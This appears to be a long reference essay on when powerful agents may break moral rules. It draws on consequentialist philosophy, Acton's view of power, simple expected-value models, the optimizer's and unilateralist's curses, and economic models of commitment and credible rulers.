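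Defending secrecy in public also gives people a reason to distrust the defender. Singer once argued that people should give away everything they can spare, but in a debate with Caplan he proposed a rough target of 10% of income. Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, concludes that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good, since he had defended that kind of concealment in print. Singer told Walker that a simple 10% standard would be esoteric morality if it raised more money than a stricter one, but that he would admit this to anyone who asked and had not endorsed the 10% figure in recent years. A philosopher can withstand this kind of suspicion, but if the foundation head published a defence of secret exceptions, every government she dealt with would have a reason to discount her promises.

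Rule-consequentialists can avoid the problem. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer and defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable to acknowledge openly and teach to children. A rule that lets an enlightened few make secret exceptions fails this requirement. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that someone who rejects secrecy even when it would do the most good is no longer a consequentialist.

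### Acton's presumption against the powerful

In *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), the historian Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy Acton had reviewed, disagreed about how severely historians should judge popes who had set up and run the Inquisition. Acton thought Creighton gave popes and kings the benefit of the doubt. He replied that any presumption should be against people who hold power, and that it should grow as their power grows. "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility," he wrote, just before his famous remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely.

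Acton complained that people excuse crimes by the powerful that they would punish if someone obscure committed them. They would hang a man like Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France. But Acton had heard that Elizabeth I asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered his minister to wipe out a Scottish clan, and historians excused them both. He called the idea that an office sanctifies its holder the worst heresy. Nagel was far more willing to let officials weigh results, but he came close to the same view when he wrote that holding office excuses less as an official's power and independence grow.

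In maxims he sent with the letter, Acton compared people who kill for private, political and religious reasons. He judged the religious killers worst because their crime comes from the better part of their nature, so they cannot be brought to repent. The same reasoning applies to a leader who breaks rules for the good of humanity. If she believes her crime was a duty, she won't feel the guilt that might lead a thief to stop.

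Creighton answered that statesmen and popes act as representatives. He thought wrongdoing on behalf of an institution or an idea was still wrongdoing, but not quite the same as wrongdoing for personal gain. In his view it was harder to prove and disturbed the wrongdoer's conscience less. He described the rulers of the past as men like himself who were "sorely tempted by the possession of power". Creighton was asking for mercy towards rulers, but his remarks also suggest that a ruler's conscience is a poor safeguard. He wrote that a clear and definite ideal of society seemed to him dangerous to those who hold it, and gave the medieval Church and its Inquisition as his example.

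Acton was telling historians how to judge the dead, not leaders how to decide. A consequentialist can separate the two completely, as Smart did with his secret gift to the hospital. Sidgwick found the same separation in common opinion about rebellions. People accept that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also think governments should always resist rebels and severely punish the leaders of failed rebellions, because otherwise others would rebel without good reason. So even if historians are right to condemn every ruler who breaks a treaty, it may still sometimes be right for a ruler to break one.

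Acton's letter contains two claims that do bear on a leader's decision. One is that historians' judgements can partly replace the courts. This gives a ruler a reason to keep rules only if she cares about her reputation after death, and historians judge her too late to save her victims. Severe histories might still deter later rulers, which is a reason for historians to write them.

Acton's other claim is that power itself makes people worse. If so, a leader should expect her judgement to have deteriorated since she took office and should rely on it less. But he supports the claim with a list of notorious rulers, which doesn't show whether power made them ruthless or ruthless people are better at gaining power. Powerful people also have more opportunities to do serious harm, and historians are more likely to record what they do. A leader wondering whether to trust herself has less need to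 know which explanation is correct, because power may have corrupted her or she may have been ruthless before she gained it.

### Self-deception and convenient inaction

Yudkowsky conjectures that people evolved to mistake their own rise to power for the common good, which would explain how power corrupts even sincere leaders. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he adds that his rule against cheating to seize power needs careful wording. If people are told only not to seize power even when doing so seems beneficial, each will answer that in their case it really would be.

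A biased leader's feeling of being justified may be only weak evidence that breaking a rule would benefit the public. Suppose that 100 leaders each have a chance to take control by breaking a rule, and that doing so would benefit the public in 10 of these cases. If the leaders were unbiased, perhaps 9 of those 10 would feel justified, along with 9 of the other 90, so the feeling would be right half the time. Suppose instead that the leaders are biased towards their own rise, and that 63 of the other 90 feel justified. Then 72 leaders feel justified and only 9 are right, which is one in eight, barely better than the one in ten we would expect without knowing how any of them felt.

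These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the argument depends on how often leaders feel justified when they are wrong. The argument can hold even if leaders are neither dishonest nor stupid. If they are only slightly biased towards feeling justified, the feeling is still useful evidence that they are right.

Yudkowsky accepts that the opposite bias would require the opposite rule. Creatures that always exaggerated the harm their self-serving acts do to others would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seemed wrong. He therefore objects to self-serving conclusions, and breaking a rule is only one way of acting on them.

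A powerful person often benefits most from keeping the rules and doing nothing. For example, a rich government might refuse to cancel a poor country's debts during a famine on the grounds that everyone must honour their agreements. Its ministers may sincerely believe this, but their belief also saves them money, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning they should distrust it. His rules against murder and cheating to gain power do not cover this case, because the ministers are not breaking any rule. He thinks it is cautious and virtuous for a person not to steal a loaf of bread even when she would gain more than the merchant would lose. Little is lost if she leaves the loaf, but many people could die if a government is similarly cautious.

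The argument condemns inaction that suits the powerful, but it seldom permits them to break rules, because they can usually correct such inaction at their own expense without wronging anyone. The government can cancel the debts lawfully, for example, and a billionaire who suspects that she is keeping too much can give the excess away.

Sometimes, though, following the rule is wrong. Suppose a border commander has orders to turn back refugees, who will probably die as a result, and disobeying would end his career. Because obedience serves his interests, his feeling that duty requires it is as suspect as a usurper's feeling that duty requires a coup. A general rule of obedience would lead him to the wrong choice, but he might avoid it if he habitually distrusted conclusions that benefit him.

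### Rules that onlookers can check

Other people have a further reason to hold powerful agents to simple rules. Communities enforce their norms largely through criticism, which works only if people can agree that someone has broken a norm. "Do whatever is best overall" is very hard to enforce against a powerful person, because she can always claim to have followed it and those who depend on her may be afraid to contradict her. The foundation head could claim that almost any use of her money was for the best. But if the rule is that she must fund the hospitals for ten years, everyone can see whether she has done so.

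This might help explain why people often judge the powerful by fixed rules, though that is speculative. In some experiments, people who felt powerful also relied more on rules in their own moral judgements, except when the rules threatened their interests. If power does have this effect, one possible reason is that others expect powerful people to rely on rules.

Onlookers can reasonably want a leader to follow a rule they can check, even if an exceptionally wise leader would do more good without one, because they cannot tell which leaders are wise. The leader has a different reason to accept such a rule. Keeping it gives others evidence about her character that explaining her calculations could not, which helps her if she needs their cooperation. If she needs nobody, she gains little from their trust, although they would still benefit from being able to predict what she will do.

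Simple rules give limited protection. A leader can follow a rule to the letter while still defeating its purpose, for example by paying for hospitals but sending the money too late to be useful. People who can see that a rule has been broken may still be unable to do anything about it. Checkable rules also tend to cover definite acts such as lying, stealing and breaking promises. They are harder to apply to a billionaire who does too little to help others, because nobody can identify a moment when the failure occurred.

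## How error, scale and the loss of correction change the calculation

Nagel, Sidgwick and Acton disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how often a powerful person judges correctly, how much harm she does when she is wrong, and how much of that harm other people will prevent. None of them gives figures, but a simple model can show how these quantities combine and which must change before power gives anyone more licence to break rules.

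### The break-even point

The model is this reference's own illustration, and all its figures are invented. An agent judges that breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it. Her reliability, r, is how often she is right when she makes such a judgement. If she is right, the world gains G. If she is wrong, it loses L, but outsiders prevent or undo a share of this loss, c. Either way, sanctions have an impartial cost, S, which includes any good she can no longer do because others have removed her or stopped working with her. The expected value of breaking the rule is:

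rG − (1 − r)(1 − c)L − S

G and L are totals for everyone affected. If breaking a promise damages trust even when it turns out well, that damage reduces G and increases L. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even reliability, above which breaking the rule has positive expected value:

((1 − c)L + S) ÷ (G + (1 − c)L)

Suppose the director of a small charity has promised money to one clinic and now wants to give it to another. If G is 10, L is 30, c is 0.5 and S is 8, outsiders would undo half the harm of a mistake, leaving 15. The break-even reliability is (15 + 8) ÷ (10 + 15), or 0.92, so she should break her promise only if more than 92% of judgements like hers are right.

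For the foundation head, gains and losses are 100 times as large. Her break-even reliability depends on what happens to correction and sanctions.

| Agent | G | L | c | S | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity director | 10 | 30 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Foundation head, with outsiders who correct half the harm | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Foundation head, with no correction | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 8 | 0.75 |
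| Foundation head, with no correction but costly sanctions | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 800 | 0.95 |

If sanctions still subtract only 8, they hardly affect the foundation head's calculation, and the reliability she needs to justify breaking her promise falls to about 0.60. Without correction, this threshold rises to about 0.75 because her mistakes do their full harm, but it is still lower than the charity director's. So at a reliability of 0.8, the director should keep her promise, while a foundation head whose mistakes go uncorrected should break hers, for an expected gain of 192. At 0.7, the foundation head should keep her promise too, because breaking it would produce an expected loss of 208.

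So far the model supports the view that power and impunity give an agent more licence. But the foundation head's bar is lower than the director's only because the sanctions have not grown with everything else. Scale alone would not lower it, since it multiplies gains and losses equally. If sanctions were also 100 times as large and outsiders still corrected half the harm, her bar would be 0.92, the same as the director's.

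Sanctions can grow with the stakes even when no court has power over the agent. The foundation head might lose the cooperation of governments as well as control of her fund. If these losses came to 800 and nobody corrected her mistakes, she would need a reliability of 0.95.

In the model, overseers stop only mistakes, which overstates their value. Real auditors and courts also obstruct acts that would have turned out well. If overseers prevented half the gain from good breaches as well as half the harm from bad ones, the foundation head's bar would be about 0.75 with or without them. Losing overseers therefore makes rule-breaking harder to justify only to the extent that they could tell good breaches from bad ones.

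### How reliable a powerful agent is likely to be

The model treats reliability as fixed, but power may change it. The economist Ronald Heiner, who began publishing models of decisions by imperfectly competent agents in 1983, was interested in the gap between an agent's competence at using information and the difficulty of her problem (Araki, *Reliability of Decision Making*, 1990). The foundation head's analysts make her more competent than the charity director, but her problems are also harder. If the gap widens, her reliability may fall even though she knows far more. Laboratory experiments offer evidence on whether power also impairs judgement directly.

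An agent with good judgement overall can still have a low r, because r covers only the cases in which the agent favours breaking the rule. In the earlier example of 100 leaders who could each take control, the unbiased ones judged 90% of all cases correctly, but they were right only half the time when they felt justified in taking control, because good opportunities were rare. If the bar is 0.75, their r of 0.5 is too low, and even they should not have acted on that feeling.

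People might choose leaders more carefully when more depends on them, which would make those leaders more reliable. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives reasons to expect less from this defence of concentrated authority. Once a selection system is well known, more candidates succeed through coaching rather than ability. Selection systems also change more slowly than the mix of abilities a society needs. And many powerful agents, including most founders and heirs, never passed through any such system.

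### Losses that grow faster than gains

Sah compares a society's rulers to investment managers. If one manager invests all of a society's wealth, the average return is the same as if many managers of similar ability each invested a part, but the results are more volatile. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Idi Amin of Uganda as examples of how much the results of concentrated authority can vary.

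In the model, suppose there is no correction and there are no sanctions. If 100 small agents each have a reliability of 0.8 and can gain 10 or lose 30, their expected total gain is 200. A single agent with the same reliability who can gain 1,000 or lose 3,000 has the same expected gain. But if the small agents err independently, they will almost never lose even 1,000 in total, while the single agent has a 20% chance of losing 3,000.

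A consequentialist who maximises expected value should mind volatility if large losses do disproportionate damage, though not for its own sake. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating falls so far that it shelves its current projects and borrowing becomes exorbitant for years. He argues that one bad dictator can quickly do enough damage to make a society perform badly for a long time. Suppose the foundation head's possible gain is 100 times the charity director's, but her possible loss is 300 times the director's because a failed health system can't easily recover. Without correction, and with sanctions still at 8, her bar rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

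Some losses are irreversible even if the agent is fully accountable. A parliament can remove a minister who has let a species die out, but it can't bring the species back. Outsiders can help with such losses only by acting before they happen.

Irreversible losses are also a reason to wait. The break-even test compares breaking a rule now with never breaking it, but an agent can often delay and learn more. At a reliability of 0.8, breaking the promise now had an expected value to the world of 192. Suppose that a year's inquiry would catch half of the foundation head's mistakes without rejecting any good decision, and that the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. Inquiring first then has an expected value of about 413, so she should wait, even though her reliability already passes the break-even test. If she could reverse the decision later with little loss, she would gain much less by waiting.

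Competition can remove this reason to wait. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a failure ruins both, no matter who caused it. The size of the ruin therefore cancels out when a rival decides whether to deploy first. Tan finds that rational rivals may then deploy even when the expected result is negative, and that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do so. This result assumes that the race has already started and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals choose before the race begins and can both keep holding back if the possible catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first.

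An impartial agent should be less eager to race than Tan's players, because a benefit counts equally whoever wins it. To justify racing, she would have to believe that her rival would take greater risks or use the victory worse. That may be true, but it is also convenient for her to believe. Tan calculates that making the first to deploy liable for twice one player's loss would remove the incentive to deploy recklessly. That amount equals the two players' combined loss from the ruin, so the sanction grows with the harm.

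### When the claimed stakes are enormous

A large enough claimed gain lowers the break-even reliability almost to zero. Suppose the foundation head believes that the hospital money could secure 1 billion units of welfare for future generations, while a mistake would still lose only 3,000 units. Her break-even reliability is then about three in a million, so she should break her promise even if she is almost certain that doing so will achieve nothing.

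Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In a well-known version by Nick Bostrom, a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it justifies the loss. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses a more respectable argument, citing research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) to exploit a descendant of Pascal who also maximises expected utility.

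The foundation head's argument works only if a mistake loses very little compared with what a success gains. But an act that could save the long-term future might also ruin it, for example by putting the wrong people in charge of a dangerous technology. If a mistake would lose the same future that a success would gain, then L equals G. With no correction and negligible sanctions, the break-even reliability is then one half, however large the future is.

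A bar of one half is too strict for many cases, because most failed attempts to improve the distant future would fail without losing that future. If only one mistake in ten would lose it, the average loss from a mistake is a tenth of G and the bar is about 9%, which is low but still thousands of times higher than three in a million. Anyone who multiplies the possible gain by billions therefore has to ask how much of that factor also applies to the loss.

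Before FTX failed, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, discussed a bet of this kind with the economist Tyler Cowen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Cowen offered him a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried questioned whether a second Earth would double the total value, and how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. Since the gain and the loss are both one Earth, the bet has a positive expected value only if the chance of winning is above one half. At 51%, the expected gain is 0.02 Earths. At 49%, the expected loss would be the same size, and no real agent could tell the two chances apart.

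Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried what would be left if he kept playing. After ten rounds, the chance that anything survives is about one in 840, but survival would mean 1,024 Earths, so the expected number rises to 1.22. Bankman-Fried replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". That answer is consistent for someone who cares only about expected value. A consequentialist who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can refuse to play, which in the model means using a larger L.

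### Why the best-looking exception disappoints

An agent can be too confident about breaking a rule even if she has no self-serving bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. This happens even if the estimates are correct on average, because an option is more likely to rank highest when its estimate is too high.

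The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of one. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85. Picking the option with the highest estimate does no harm here, since the options are equally good, but whoever picks it will expect a benefit that doesn't exist.

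Real differences between options reduce the problem but don't remove it. When three options are spaced one standard deviation apart in true value, people who trust the estimates choose the best one 73% of the time, but they still overrate their choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22, but *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in the simulation.

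Disappointment also grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it reaches about two standard deviations when there are 30. This matters for powerful agents because they have many options. If the foundation head's analysts compare 30 vaccine programmes that would each really do 100 units of good, and their estimates have a standard error of 15, the best-looking programme will seem to do about 130. If the promised hospitals do 115, which she knows fairly well after three years of funding them, she will break her promise and so do less good.

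Better analysis would help. If it cut the standard error to 5, the best programme would seem to do about 110, and she would keep funding the hospitals. Power therefore makes this problem worse if it adds options faster than it improves the estimates. The problem is also worse when the agent has good knowledge of what following the rule would achieve but has to guess at the results of the alternatives, as is often the case.

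Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, which they call disciplined scepticism. The agent starts from what is typical for options of the same kind and moves towards a new estimate only as far as its accuracy justifies. If vaccine programmes typically do 100 units and vary with a standard deviation of 5, while the estimates have a standard error of 15, she should believe 25 ÷ (25 + 225), or one tenth, of any apparent advantage over the typical programme. She should then treat a programme that seems to do 130 units as doing 103, well below the hospitals' 115. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, mentions a similar Bayesian analysis in a paper its author co-wrote, which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

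This kind of correction works in practice when there is plenty of data. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of it at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods. Unlike a company that runs many experiments, a head of state considering breaking a treaty for the first time can't learn from experience what results are typical. She has to choose her own starting point, and her hopes may influence the choice.

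### When several people could each act alone

Other people's decisions can also reveal that an agent's estimate is too high. The winner of an auction often pays too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a similar problem arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want only the common good, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

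If an act would be harmful and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1, this is 41% for five people and 65% for ten. If they all relied on the same flawed report and made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 10% however many people there were.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

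The unilateralist's curse makes whoever is about to act less reliable. Suppose half of the possible acts are good, and each person approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Someone who knows only her own judgement is right 90% of the time when she approves. If an equally good judge has independently refused, her chance of being right falls to 50%. If two such judges have refused, it falls to 10%. Her own evidence is as strong as before, but the refusals are evidence that she is mistaken.

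This argument applies only when several people could each take the same action on their own. It doesn't apply to the foundation head's promise, because nobody else can break it. But several large funders might each be able to pay for the release of mosquitoes with a gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. The most optimistic funder would then decide for everyone. If the law requires a permit, a single regulator decides, but each funder powerful enough to ignore the law adds another person who can act alone.

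Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They might begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this can be slow, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sharing is also self-defeating if the dispute is about whether to reveal dangerous information.

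If people can't communicate, each can ask what she would believe if everyone else had judged the act less favourably than she did. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of possible acts and the errors in each person's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can act, at least 1.

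People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. In a simulation with five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as a decision-maker who knew the true value. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

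Choosing who votes is harder. If only those able to act have a vote, the voters may be too optimistic, because people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the act may affect millions of people who have no vote. If ten billionaires outvote an eleventh, they correct for his optimism, but they may still share a mistake that poorer people would have noticed.

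### When deference blocks good acts

Requiring agreement prevents some good acts as well as some mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a polyarchy, in which either of two people can approve a project alone, with a hierarchy, in which both must approve it. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects, and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. Which does better depends on how common good projects are, how accurate the reviewers are and how the losses compare with the gains.

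The table below applies their formula to invented figures. Half of the projects are good, and each reviewer independently approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. The entries show the average value per project considered.

| Who decides | Good projects gain 1,000, bad ones lose 3,000 | Good projects gain 3,000, bad ones lose 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 300 | 1,300 |
| Either of two people | 210 | 1,390 |
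| Two people who must agree | 390 | 1,210 |

Requiring a second approval improves results when mistakes do more harm than successes do good, and worsens them when the reverse is true. Sah and Stiglitz concluded in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) that the conditions favouring independent decisions seemed more plausible. But they acknowledged in 1985 that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect the results of others. A powerful agent's decision to break a rule nearly always affects other people in this way.

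One person acting alone can also block a good act. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the member most pessimistic about the resolution decides for everyone. A powerful agent should therefore be as suspicious of her judgment when she alone wants to block an act as when she alone wants to perform one.

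Another objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them, and that it is not clear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support them. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars may have deferred too much to authority for reasons unrelated to the curse. In that case, the curse would have moved those scholars closer to the right amount of independence, and a principle that made them more cautious would have done harm.

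Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him, though a vote that included the public might not have. His colleagues' restraint is also weaker evidence that leaking was wrong than it seems if some of them kept quiet for fear of prison. An agent beyond punishment should therefore ask whether others have held back because they think an act is harmful or because they fear punishment.

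## Models of why powerful agents still need to be trusted

The break-even model treated the loss from sanctions, S, as fixed. Much of that loss comes from other people withdrawing their cooperation, so its size depends on how much the agent still needs them. Economists and political scientists have modelled this dependence, and some conclude that even a ruler whom no court can punish often does better by keeping his word.

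### A repeated game

Suppose an agent deals with the same partner again and again. As long as she keeps faith, the partner's cooperation is worth C to her in each period. She can cheat once for an immediate gain of T, but with probability p the partner finds out and never cooperates again. The discount factor, d, is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. It is below one because she is impatient or because the relationship may end anyway. The lost cooperation would be worth dC in the next period, d²C in the one after, and so on, which adds up to dC ÷ (1 − d). So she keeps faith if:

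pdC ÷ (1 − d) ≥ T

The table uses invented figures, with d at 0.9 and a gain from cheating of 60.

| Situation | p | C | Expected loss from cheating | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner, who is sure to find out | 1 | 10 | 90 | Keeps faith |
| One partner, who has an even chance of finding out | 0.5 | 10 | 45 | Cheats |
| One partner, whom she can partly replace | 1 | 4 | 36 | Cheats |
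| Three replaceable partners, all watching | 1 | 4 each | 108 | Keeps faith |

Power can weaken an agent's reason to keep her commitments by helping her hide what she does or by giving her other partners to turn to. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, for example, North and Weingast (1989) describe how Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale and could fund him instead.

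But powerful agents tend to have many partners. The foundation head may be able to manage if one government stops working with her, but not if all of them do. Whether she has more or less reason than an ordinary person to keep her commitments therefore depends largely on whether each partner hears how she treats the others and responds.

In the game, partners never come back after an agent cheats. If they came back after three periods, the loss in the first row would be about 24 instead of 90, and the agent would cheat. Partners who badly need a powerful agent's money may well come back that soon.

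Danger also weakens the agent's reason to keep her word, because it lowers d. If d fell to 0.8, the loss in the first row would be 40, and she would cheat. North and Weingast observe that rulers fighting a war for survival cared much less about future loans, and that they often broke their promises to lenders under the strain of major wars.

A consequentialist has to measure C and T by the good they do for everyone, so she subtracts her partner's losses from T. She also has no reason to discount future welfare just because it comes later, though she still has to allow for the chance that the relationship ends. Both changes make her more likely to keep her promises. But a partner who expects her to break a promise whenever strangers would gain more still can't trust it.

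### Why absolute rulers attract few supporters

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) models rulers who have no law above them. He imagines an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. A leader wins the island by defeating the current ruler in battle, and then must fight off challengers who arrive at random. The more captains the leader has, the better his chances in these battles. Captains risk a lot by fighting, so they join him only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. But he can rule without them between battles, so once he has won, he is tempted to keep their pay.

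If a leader could cheat his captains without any consequences, nobody would fight for him. Myerson therefore defines an absolute leader as one who is deserted by any captain he cheats, but whose other captains don't hear about it. Such a leader can be trusted to keep paying a small force, because losing any of it would put him in too much danger. With a larger force, he would gain by quietly dropping some of his captains, since the rest would keep fighting for the same pay, unaware that their chances had got worse. Captains can foresee this, so they refuse to join a large force under an absolute leader.

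Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always do better if he could commit to keeping more captains than this. He can do so by gathering them in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. If he cheats a captain, the members of a weak court refuse to fight for him when the next challenger comes, while those of a strong court bring him down at once.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 per period and a challenger arrives every five periods on average. An absolute leader can't raise any force if his rivals have more than about 12 captains each, and a leader with a weak court can't if they have more than about 16. Leaders with strong courts can have 30 captains each, so a leader without a strong court can't compete with them.

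The difference comes from what a ruler could gain by cheating. With 30 captains, their pay takes 75 of the 90. By Myerson's formulas, a ruler who keeps paying them can expect future income worth 100. If he has a weak court, he could stop paying and keep the whole 90 until the next challenger defeated him, which would be worth 360. If he has a strong court, he would lose everything as soon as he stopped paying. The captains can therefore believe that he will pay them only if he has a strong court.

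The model therefore gives even a selfish leader a reason to let others remove him. But it assumes that he can't easily replace his captains, because, as Myerson notes, a leader who could always recruit freely would have no incentive to pay the old ones. It also assumes that people judge a leader correctly before they help him into power. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their own courtiers, and Myerson suggests that such tyrants survive by spreading suspicion, so that nobody dares to organise against them. He treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged what they would do. That may be right, but it implies that a leader can win without a court if he can fool his early supporters.

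### Showing good intentions by giving up control

Myerson's model assumes that everyone knows what the leader wants, but people often can't tell whether a leader means well. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2007) examines this problem for American presidents. It calls an executive well-motivated if he chooses the policies that voters would choose if they knew what he knows. An ill-motivated executive can make the same speeches, so voters may refuse both kinds of executive powers that they would gladly give to a well-motivated one. A well-motivated president is therefore worse off when nobody can check what presidents do.

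A well-motivated executive can earn trust by doing something that would hurt an ill-motivated one more. Suppose that new powers are worth 20 to any president. By submitting to an independent commission, an honest president would lose 5 through delay, but a dishonest one would lose 30 because the commission would block his private aims. The honest president gains 15 by accepting the commission and the powers together, while the dishonest one would lose 10. If only honest presidents accept, voters can trust those who do. But if the powers were worth 40 to the dishonest president, he would accept too. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that bad rulers may be patient enough to give up some control now for more power later, since many dictators have been far-sighted.

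Many of their proposals are forms of self-binding, in which an agent deliberately creates checks that can stop or punish it, while others only send a signal.

| What the president does | Why it might win trust | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to follow an independent commission, or lets it review his decisions | Breaking the promise would be politically expensive | He loses some control over policy |
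| Appoints members of the other party | They see secret information and can expose abuses | They may leak to damage him |
| Chooses policies that his own party dislikes | Voters infer that he has good reasons | It works only if he happens to have the right reputation |
| Opens his decision-making to outsiders | Bad motives are harder to act on in public | Advisers may posture, and some policies need secrecy |
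| Acts abroad only with other countries | Countries with different interests are unlikely to share a hidden aim | They may block a justified intervention |
| Accepts legal liability for abuses, without proof of fault | Only a president who meant to avoid abuses would agree | He would probably need Congress to pass a law |
| Holds news conferences | He shows that he has mastered the details | Good presidents may not care about details |
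| Makes clear campaign promises | Changing course later would damage his reputation | Many promises are too vague to hold him to |

A president could also ask Congress to combine new powers with new oversight. Franklin Roosevelt used one of the less demanding methods when he put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the army and navy departments. Posner and Vermeule suggest that George W. Bush could have promised not to invade Iraq unless a commission found substantial evidence of weapons of mass destruction. He would still have had the legal authority to invade, but using it against the commission's findings would have hurt him politically.

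Presidents can repeal their own orders, so usually only the prospect of political damage binds them. This makes the method less useful to an unaccountable agent, who may not face such damage. To bind herself, she might have to give up control altogether. The foundation head, for example, could transfer the ten years of hospital money to independent trustees. The country could then rely on the money, but she could no longer move it if the hospitals turned out to be useless.

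Some agents can't bind themselves even when they want to. In *The paradox of power*, Mechanick (2026) quotes an account from the US office that awarded semiconductor manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS Act. Some applicants were uneasy about contracts that left so much to the government's discretion, and wanted courts to hold it to the ordinary commercial standard of reasonableness. The office's lawyers decided it had no authority to agree to this.

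Posner and Vermeule accept that a well-motivated executive can get the facts wrong, so proving his good intentions doesn't prove his good judgement. Working with a commission or a sceptical colleague may catch such mistakes as well as show his motives, whereas defying his own party only shows his motives. On consequentialist grounds, the best forms of self-binding therefore help correct mistakes as well as earn trust.

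Self-binding also depends on the agent wanting it. Posner and Vermeule criticise the legal scholar Neal Katyal for proposing checks within the executive branch while apparently assuming that presidents want as much power as they can get. A president like that would have no reason to adopt such checks.

### The English Crown and its lenders

The best-known historical evidence that limits can strengthen a ruler comes from English government borrowing. According to North and Weingast, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617 for one year at 10% interest. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew. They had to renew the loan every year, received no interest for several years, and didn't get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the Crown seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

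The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterwards, the Crown couldn't dismiss judges at will or change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest. Since Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, William had reason to believe he could lose his throne too.

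Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the Crown because it could no longer easily cheat them, and that this trust helped it defeat France.

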